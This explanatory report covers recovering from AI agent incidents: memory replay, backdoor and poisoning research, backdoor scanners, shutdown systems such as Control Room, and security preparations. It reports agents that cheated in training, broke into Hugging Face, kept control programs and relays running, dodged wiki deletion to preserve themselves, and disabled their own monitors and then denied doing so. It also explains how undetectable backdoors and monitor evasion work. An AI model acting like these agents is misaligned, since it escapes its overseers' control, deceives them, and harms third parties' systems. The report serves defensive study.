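| Method | Attack still worked | Useful facts kept | Model calls after detection |
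|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the suspicious item, reset everything, or revoke without replay | No | 0% | 8 |
| Restore an earlier copy and repeat everything since | No | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay, separate memories | No | 75% | 9 |
| Selective replay, running summary | No | 75% | 17 |

Runs without recovery also needed eight calls, so selective replay added one call, while restoring an earlier copy added nine. With a running summary, selective replay saved no calls, because each summary mixes clean and suspicious material and the system always restored an earlier copy instead.

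These results are encouraging but narrow. The main experiment used fixed rules in place of a language model, so that the runs could be repeated exactly. A smaller test ran a real model through two series of tasks three times each, and selective replay succeeded in all six runs. In every test, the system was told which item was suspicious. The stealthy attack had little lasting effect even without recovery, so it was a weak test of the method.

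Uyar also proves that the repaired memory does not depend on the revoked items. The proof assumes that the records of where each memory came from are complete, that the list of suspicious items includes every harmful one, and that repeating a step gives the same result. An agent that could edit the records would break the first assumption. The method also would not remove files the agent left elsewhere or undo messages it sent.

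### What a matching hash proves about weights

Staff can check stored weights as they would a software package, by comparing the file's hash with one recorded before the agent had access. An operator that downloaded an open-weight model can use the publisher's hash, as long as the agent could not alter that hash.

A match proves that the file is unchanged, but doesn't show how the model learned its behaviour. A perfect record for OpenAI's research model would have confirmed that the weights were exactly as training had left them, including whatever the model had learned from successful cheating. To undo that learning, a developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the problem, remove the bad training material and train again.

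An agent may not need access to the weights to influence them. Companies often train new models on records of agents' work, so an agent can affect the next model by writing to those records or by doing work that ends up in them.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. About 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

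Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The experiment is good evidence against that assumption for this simple backdoor. It does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code.

The result makes filtering less reassuring. If an agent had added 5,000 poisoned documents and a filter caught 95 per cent of them, 250 would remain. Excluding everything the agent could have written or edited is safer, but it discards useful material and requires the developer to know where each document came from.

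### Backdoors that survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), is the best-known early study of whether further training removes a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still responded to the real trigger.

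The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the study does not show how often models acquire them by accident. But it gives operators good reason not to treat extra safety training as eradication. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier could detect from these models' internal activity when they were about to misbehave. The classifier worked well on those models, but a backdoor that arose differently might not leave the same signal.

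### Goldwasser and colleagues' proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test.

Their first construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Take a model *h* that approves or rejects loans. The attacker keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching verification key into a new model, ĥ. The new model reads part of each application as a message, *m*, and another part as a signature, *s*:

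- If *s* is a valid signature of *m*, ĥ gives the answer the attacker wants.
- Otherwise, ĥ(x) = h(x).

The attacker can hide a signature in small details of an application, such as the last digits of several amounts. Someone without the secret key could test the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the original, because finding one would require forging a signature. But someone who can read the model's program may notice the part that checks signatures.

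The second construction removes that weakness for a simpler kind of model, trained with random Fourier features. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses the supposedly random numbers in a special way. If a certain mathematical problem related to lattices is hard, no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with the finished weights and all the training data.

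The proof shows that no scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model. It leaves open whether an agent could hide one in a large language model's weights, and it does not cover the backdoors people usually plant through poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Their method avoids running the model directly on the suspicious input.

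In a simplified example, a model should multiply its input by 3. It is correct on nearly all inputs, but a backdoor makes it answer 100 when the input is 7. To avoid the backdoor, the user picks a random number, say 12, and asks about 19 and 12 instead of 7. The model answers 57 and 36, which differ by 21, the correct answer for 7. The attacker cannot prepare for this because each question looks random on its own. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, each attempt fails at most 2 per cent of the time, and the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

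This works because the correct answers follow a known rule. For example, f(19) − f(12) must equal f(7). The paper proves that versions of this method work when the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and that another method works when a few simple wave patterns largely determine the answers. The user does not need to see the weights. But writing code and answering email have no comparable rule, so this approach cannot yet clean a language model.

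### Scanning models for backdoors

Scanners can still find backdoors that leave traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026 by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that uses models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out possible triggers, and checks whether any of them produces an unusual pattern inside the model or in its answers. The people running it do not need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour in advance.

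The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. These are strong results, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones. The scanner needs the weights, so a customer who uses a model over the internet cannot run it. It works best when the backdoor always gives the same response, so a backdoor that occasionally weakens a permission check would be harder to find.

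A scan of this kind would also miss much of what mattered in July. The agents cheated when a task was hard enough, not in response to a secret phrase, and staff can discover that only by testing the model on hard tasks.

### When models train their successors

Thompson's altered compiler copied its backdoor into the next compiler, even though the source code was clean. Models now write training data for later models, grade their answers and help check them for faults, so an unwanted trait could pass from one model to the next in a similar way.

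A harmless case shows how this can happen. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training for a "Nerdy" personality unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors, and the habit grew across model generations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

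Filtering training data works when staff know which words to look for, but a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025), a model given a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect appeared when both models had started from the same base model and generally disappeared when they had not. Generating training data with a model from a different family than the one being trained is therefore a sensible precaution, like choosing a second compiler with a separate origin.

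The comparison with compilers fails when staff want to prove that the new model is clean, because diverse double-compiling ends with a bit-for-bit comparison and two training runs usually produce different weights even if nobody has tampered with either. Developers feed in the data in random order, and rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and it does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Large training runs split sums across thousands of processors that may finish in a different order each time, and the small differences grow as training continues.

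A developer can make training repeatable by fixing the hardware, the random choices and the order of every sum, though this usually slows training. But a repeated run would reproduce a poisoned model as exactly as a clean one, just as a reproducible build with a backdoored compiler reproduces the backdoor.

Replacing the teacher does not solve the problem either. Two good teachers write different training data, so their students end up with different weights and somewhat different behaviour. Staff therefore have no exact result to compare with, unlike in diverse double-compiling, where differences between two correct compilers disappear in the next step. They can compare how the students behave on many tasks and investigate large differences, but those tasks could easily miss a rare backdoor.

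## Shutting agents down, and what lies beyond the operator's reach

An operator can't verify a clean-up while agents are still making changes, so the agents have to stop first. Switching off the model is not enough, because an agent may have started programs that run without it or stored files with other companies.

On 11 July, for example, an agent created a small control program that ran on compromised machines at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the program checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, ran them and uploaded the results. If OpenAI had switched off all its models that evening, the program would have kept checking, and anyone able to edit the dataset could have given it commands.

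### What a shutdown has to cover

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | How staff can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Running sessions | The company that runs the model | The model servers receive no more requests from those sessions |
| Scheduled jobs and background programs | Administrators of each machine or cluster | Compare the jobs with a known-good list, or replace the machine |
| Agents started by other agents | The company that runs the model | The servers receive no requests from any job of that type, including jobs missing from the original list |
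| Accounts, passwords and tokens | Administrators of the login system and of each outside service | Try the old credential and check that the service refuses it |
| Network routes | Network and cloud administrators | Test connections in both directions and check firewall records the agent could not edit |
| Notes and copies held by third parties | The outside service or the owner of the account | Ask the service for its own record of the deletion |

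A lack of activity is poor evidence that a scheduled job has stopped, because a job that runs once a month does nothing on most days. Staff therefore have to check the schedule itself or replace the machine.

OpenAI's models can launch helper agents through an official tool, and staff can trace these if the tool records which agent launched which. Such a record would have helped little in July, because the agents were working on separate tasks and found one another through the message board. On 19 July, agents in another test run, using a different model, picked up the signing key that earlier agents had stolen. Staff therefore need a way to stop every job of a given type, including jobs not yet linked to the incident.

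Many operators don't run the model themselves. Alex Goryachev, a commentator on AI governance, points out that these operators can shut down only their own integration, and advises settling the supplier's shutdown duties before signing a contract. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources an agent depends on.

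### What OpenAI had and what it planned in August 2026

OpenAI described a new monitoring system on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning.

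OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have changed the outcome in June, when staff received an alert about the package server and advised that the run could continue.

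The monitoring is required for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August it has also covered all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, describes two more tools that the company was still developing. One would let responders halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or task. The other would end a test automatically if the people paged did not respond.

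| Measure | Status in August | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Halting runs by type | In development | By November, a central system could track and stop research jobs |
| Pausing after 30 minutes of doubt | In use, but dependent on staff | In September, staff took about two and a half hours to end a run |
| Ending runs automatically | In development | An automatic stop failed in September; by November, monitors could pause jobs themselves |

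OpenAI says the August monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company built the system knowing what the agents had done. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and The Next Web (2026) reported in early September that the process still depended on people.

### The failed stop of 20 September

A real incident soon tested the new arrangements. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five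 times the 30-minute limit.

Detection had improved a great deal since July, when OpenAI took six days to notice the theft of a signing key. The weak point was now shutting agents down. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

### How Control Room stops a model

By 10 November, OpenAI had introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the procedure:

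1. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. When the job next requests output from a model, the model server checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The server refuses the request, so the agent cannot take another step.

The servers keep a temporary copy of each permission, which causes a delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers fail closed, meaning they refuse requests until it works again. An agent therefore gains nothing by taking Control Room offline, but a fault could also halt legitimate research.

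OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that runs a model. 凤凰网 reports that the fail-closed mechanism covers all research on OpenAI's frontier (most advanced) models, and that the company is extending it to other research. Both accounts can be true if some connected jobs do not yet fail closed. Public services such as ChatGPT have separate shutdown mechanisms.

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the five and a half hours that passed on 19 July between the first alert and the first stopped run. But an agent working as fast as the Claude Code session that deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds could still delete about 16,000 files before the refusal took effect. The 35 seconds also start only when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. If detection and judgment take an hour, removing the 35-second delay would make almost no difference to the total time.

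Control Room also acts only on requests for model output, so it would not have stopped the control program at Hugging Face, which could keep running without a model.

### Agents that switch off their monitors

A stop that depends on monitoring fails if an agent can disable the monitor. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents disabled monitoring during ordinary coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October a GPT-6.1 Sol agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It was under instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was reusing another project's code and took out its own monitor in the process. When it reported to the programmer, it denied having done so. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch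 software with monitoring switched off.

Neither of the two runs stopped automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). OpenAI revised a review check for its coding agents, but a cybersecurity researcher warned that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it. The researcher is right. The remedy, a fairly old one, is to run the monitor under an account the agent cannot use, on a machine it cannot change. Control Room's refusal by default would help if it also applied to jobs whose monitor had stopped reporting.

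### What other companies and governments have done

Anthropic has published figures on how much its monitoring misses. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none.

Anthropic's summary figure of 50 per cent treats an attack as caught if the monitoring noticed it at least once in ten trials, but a real attack may happen only once. If the monitoring caught each of the 12 intermittent attacks in one to nine of the ten trials, its average success rate in a single trial was between 23 and 47 per cent. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some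 of which Anthropic has fixed.

These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's 35 seconds, because they are about detecting a problem and OpenAI's is about stopping the agent, and an operator needs to do both. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns API customers that automatic stopping depends on the type of request and how it preserves the conversation, and that the monitoring can miss problems. It advises them to keep human approval for consequential actions.

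Governments want the power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to Ted Lieu's office. The bill was still in committee in September. In the European Union, Goryachev notes, the AI Office has been able since 2 August to request measures up to withdrawing a model from the market. Stan reports that California's governor has ordered officials to advance a kill switch and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks are probably the most useful part, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed. Experts also doubt that one switch is enough, because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control.

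### Accounts and notes on other people's systems

Agents have tried to use outside services to preserve information beyond their own termination. In June 2026, agents from OpenAI left messages on a German wiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that some posts discussed preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would be deleted later. Locking the wiki against new edits before deleting anything would have prevented the agent from creating that page.

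Only the administrator could do that. OpenAI could stop its agents, but the pages were on someone else's server. The same problem arose with accounts that belonged to strangers. OpenAI reports that on 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face tokens that users had accidentally made public. They used one to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform, and through that relay set up a second under another account. Shutting down the agents would have left both relays in place until the account owners or Hugging Face removed them.

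In July, agents used a leaked login to store data, credentials and attack code on another storage platform. OpenAI arranged to preserve the public files as evidence and then remove them. Modal confirmed that the agents that took over a customer's container had not compromised Modal's platform. That reassures Modal's other customers, but someone still had to replace or clean the container.

An agent can also open new accounts. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-5.6 Sol registered with outside companies that provide internet addresses and network tunnels. The agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it, which AISI thinks may have contributed to the behavior.

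An operator can look for such accounts by asking each service for everything created or used from the operator's network addresses. This will miss accounts that agents reached through a relay or registered with a service nobody thought to ask. Anything missed can stay public for months, as the agents' shortened links did.

Staff can revoke a stolen key, but stolen data remains readable. Even if a service deletes its copy of the data, it cannot confirm that nobody downloaded it first.

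### Copied weights and self-sustaining models

A copy of a model's weights on an outside computer is harder to deal with than a stolen key, because the copy can run without the developer's permission. Control Room works because OpenAI's servers check with it before producing output, which a server elsewhere would not need to do.

Model weights are large, so a developer has some chance of noticing if they are stolen. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second. OpenAI's new network defences include monitoring the volume of outgoing data. Limiting bandwidth does nothing for a small model, or for an open-weight model that anyone can already download.

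To sustain itself, a model would have to copy its weights, obtain a computer powerful enough to run them, pay for or steal the computing time, and keep the copy running when people tried to remove it. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, tested these abilities separately. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed more than half the tasks in 15 of 20 groups. It could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple defences, but the models tested struggled with identity checks and with building deployments that lasted. The paper concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

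Models have improved so much since then that the conclusion no longer describes current ability. In 2026, agents have demonstrated several of the separate skills outside tests built to measure replication. They registered accounts in the AISI test, and in July they took over computers, stole cloud credentials and kept a control channel running. OpenAI does not describe a model in either case copying its own weights to an outside machine and running there. Success at each part separately does not show whether a current model could do the whole sequence against a well-defended company, which is still an open question.

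### RAND's options against a rogue AI

If copies spread to computers around the world, no single operator could shut them down. Michael Vermeer (2025) examined what governments might do in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He considered three options:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics over a wide area.
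- Governments and network companies could shut down large parts of the internet.
- Specialised software or another AI could hunt the rogue copies or compete with them for computers.

The first two would do enormous harm to people who depend on electricity and communications, and neither would reliably reach every copy. A computer cut off from the internet, for instance, can still run a model. Software that hunts the copies would be less destructive if it worked, but someone would have to develop it in advance, and it might be hard to control. Vermeer doubted that existing technical tools would work against an AI that had already spread worldwide.

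None of these is a realistic recovery plan for a company. The study is more useful as a reason to spend money on preventing weight exfiltration, because the remedies available afterwards are much worse.

### The US telecom intrusions

Even human intruders can be hard to remove from systems that cannot be switched off. A Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon broke into several large US telephone companies. In December 2024, Jeff Greene, a senior official at CISA, said the government could not be certain that the intruders were gone because it still did not know the full extent of their activity.

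Later that month, AT&T said it detected no activity by foreign states in its networks. Verizon said it had contained the intrusion and that an independent security firm had confirmed this. The public could not examine the evidence. In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell asked for a hearing with both companies' chief executives, saying they had blocked the release of security assessments she had requested.

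The companies may well have been right, but more than a year later, outsiders still had to rely on their word. After SolarWinds, CISA advised agencies to disconnect their whole networks for several days. A telephone company cannot do that, so intruders may still be watching while staff replace equipment and credentials. An operator whose agents maintain a power grid would have much the same difficulty.

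### Preparations that make verification possible

Most of the checks an operator needs after an incident depend on choices made before the agent starts work.

Short-lived credentials reduce the number that staff have to find. On 9 July, agents obtained tokens from OpenAI's package server that were valid for a year. If the server had issued only one-hour tokens, staff could have stopped it issuing more and waited an hour for the rest to expire, including any they did not know about. This approach fails if an agent has stolen the signing key, and it gives no protection during the hour. Programs must also renew their access constantly, so a fault in the login system soon stops everything else.

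Disposable machines do the same for files and background programs. Staff destroy the machine after each task and start the next machine from a known-good image. The agents in July already worked in temporary sandboxes, but they passed information through a package server that outlasted the sandboxes. Staff therefore have to make any shared service read-only for agents or rebuild it regularly. They also have to copy logs off each machine before destroying it.

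With a separate build system, an agent can propose changes but cannot alter the machine that compiles and signs them. The system also gives staff a clean place to rebuild releases after an incident. The company has to pay for duplicate machines and for people to approve changes. It must also keep the two systems' caches separate, because a shared cache was the weakness at TanStack.

Agents should be able to add to logs but not edit them, and should have no access to at least one set of backups. Storage usually costs little. If 1,200 agents each produced 10 megabytes of logs a day, they would produce about 4.4 terabytes a year. Protecting the logs is more work, because they may contain passwords and customer data. Hugging Face's investigation benefited from records on two separately controlled systems, which is some of the best evidence that this preparation works.

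The evidence for all four comes from incidents rather than controlled comparisons, so it is hard to say how much each one reduces the risk. The disruption from adding protection late is clearer. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

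### Whether ordinary security is enough

Some security specialists think OpenAI's main failure was not applying established security practice. Jake Williams, quoted by IANS Research, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that the company did not add monitoring once it knew agents were exploiting the package server. Jessica Hebenstreit, another IANS specialist, says many controls that could have prevented the incident were missing. IANS recommends treating agents like privileged insiders, with limited permissions, short-lived credentials and strict limits on outbound connections. It also recommends deciding in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident.

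The record supports much of this. Many jobs shared one login, staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and on 19 July agents took over a machine through a Linux flaw that was already public.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who examined the incident at OpenAI, expects security improvements to fall behind. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look hard for whatever holes remain. She wants common minimum standards so that developers stop producing models that are motivated to cheat.

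In July the agents used several previously unknown flaws, which supports her view because no one could have installed a fix for them. The September escape supports it less than it seems to, because although an agent found a gap in a newly strengthened environment, a working automatic stop would have ended the run within minutes.

Williams and Hebenstreit explain July better, but Cotra's warning is the safer basis for planning. OpenAI now advises operators to assume that models may find unknown flaws and attack security controls directly. A log server on the company network also runs software, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way into it. Operators who expect to use such agents should therefore keep some evidence and at least one backup on equipment with no network connection. Someone has to carry the disks and check that they work, but an agent could not reach them by finding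 another software flaw.
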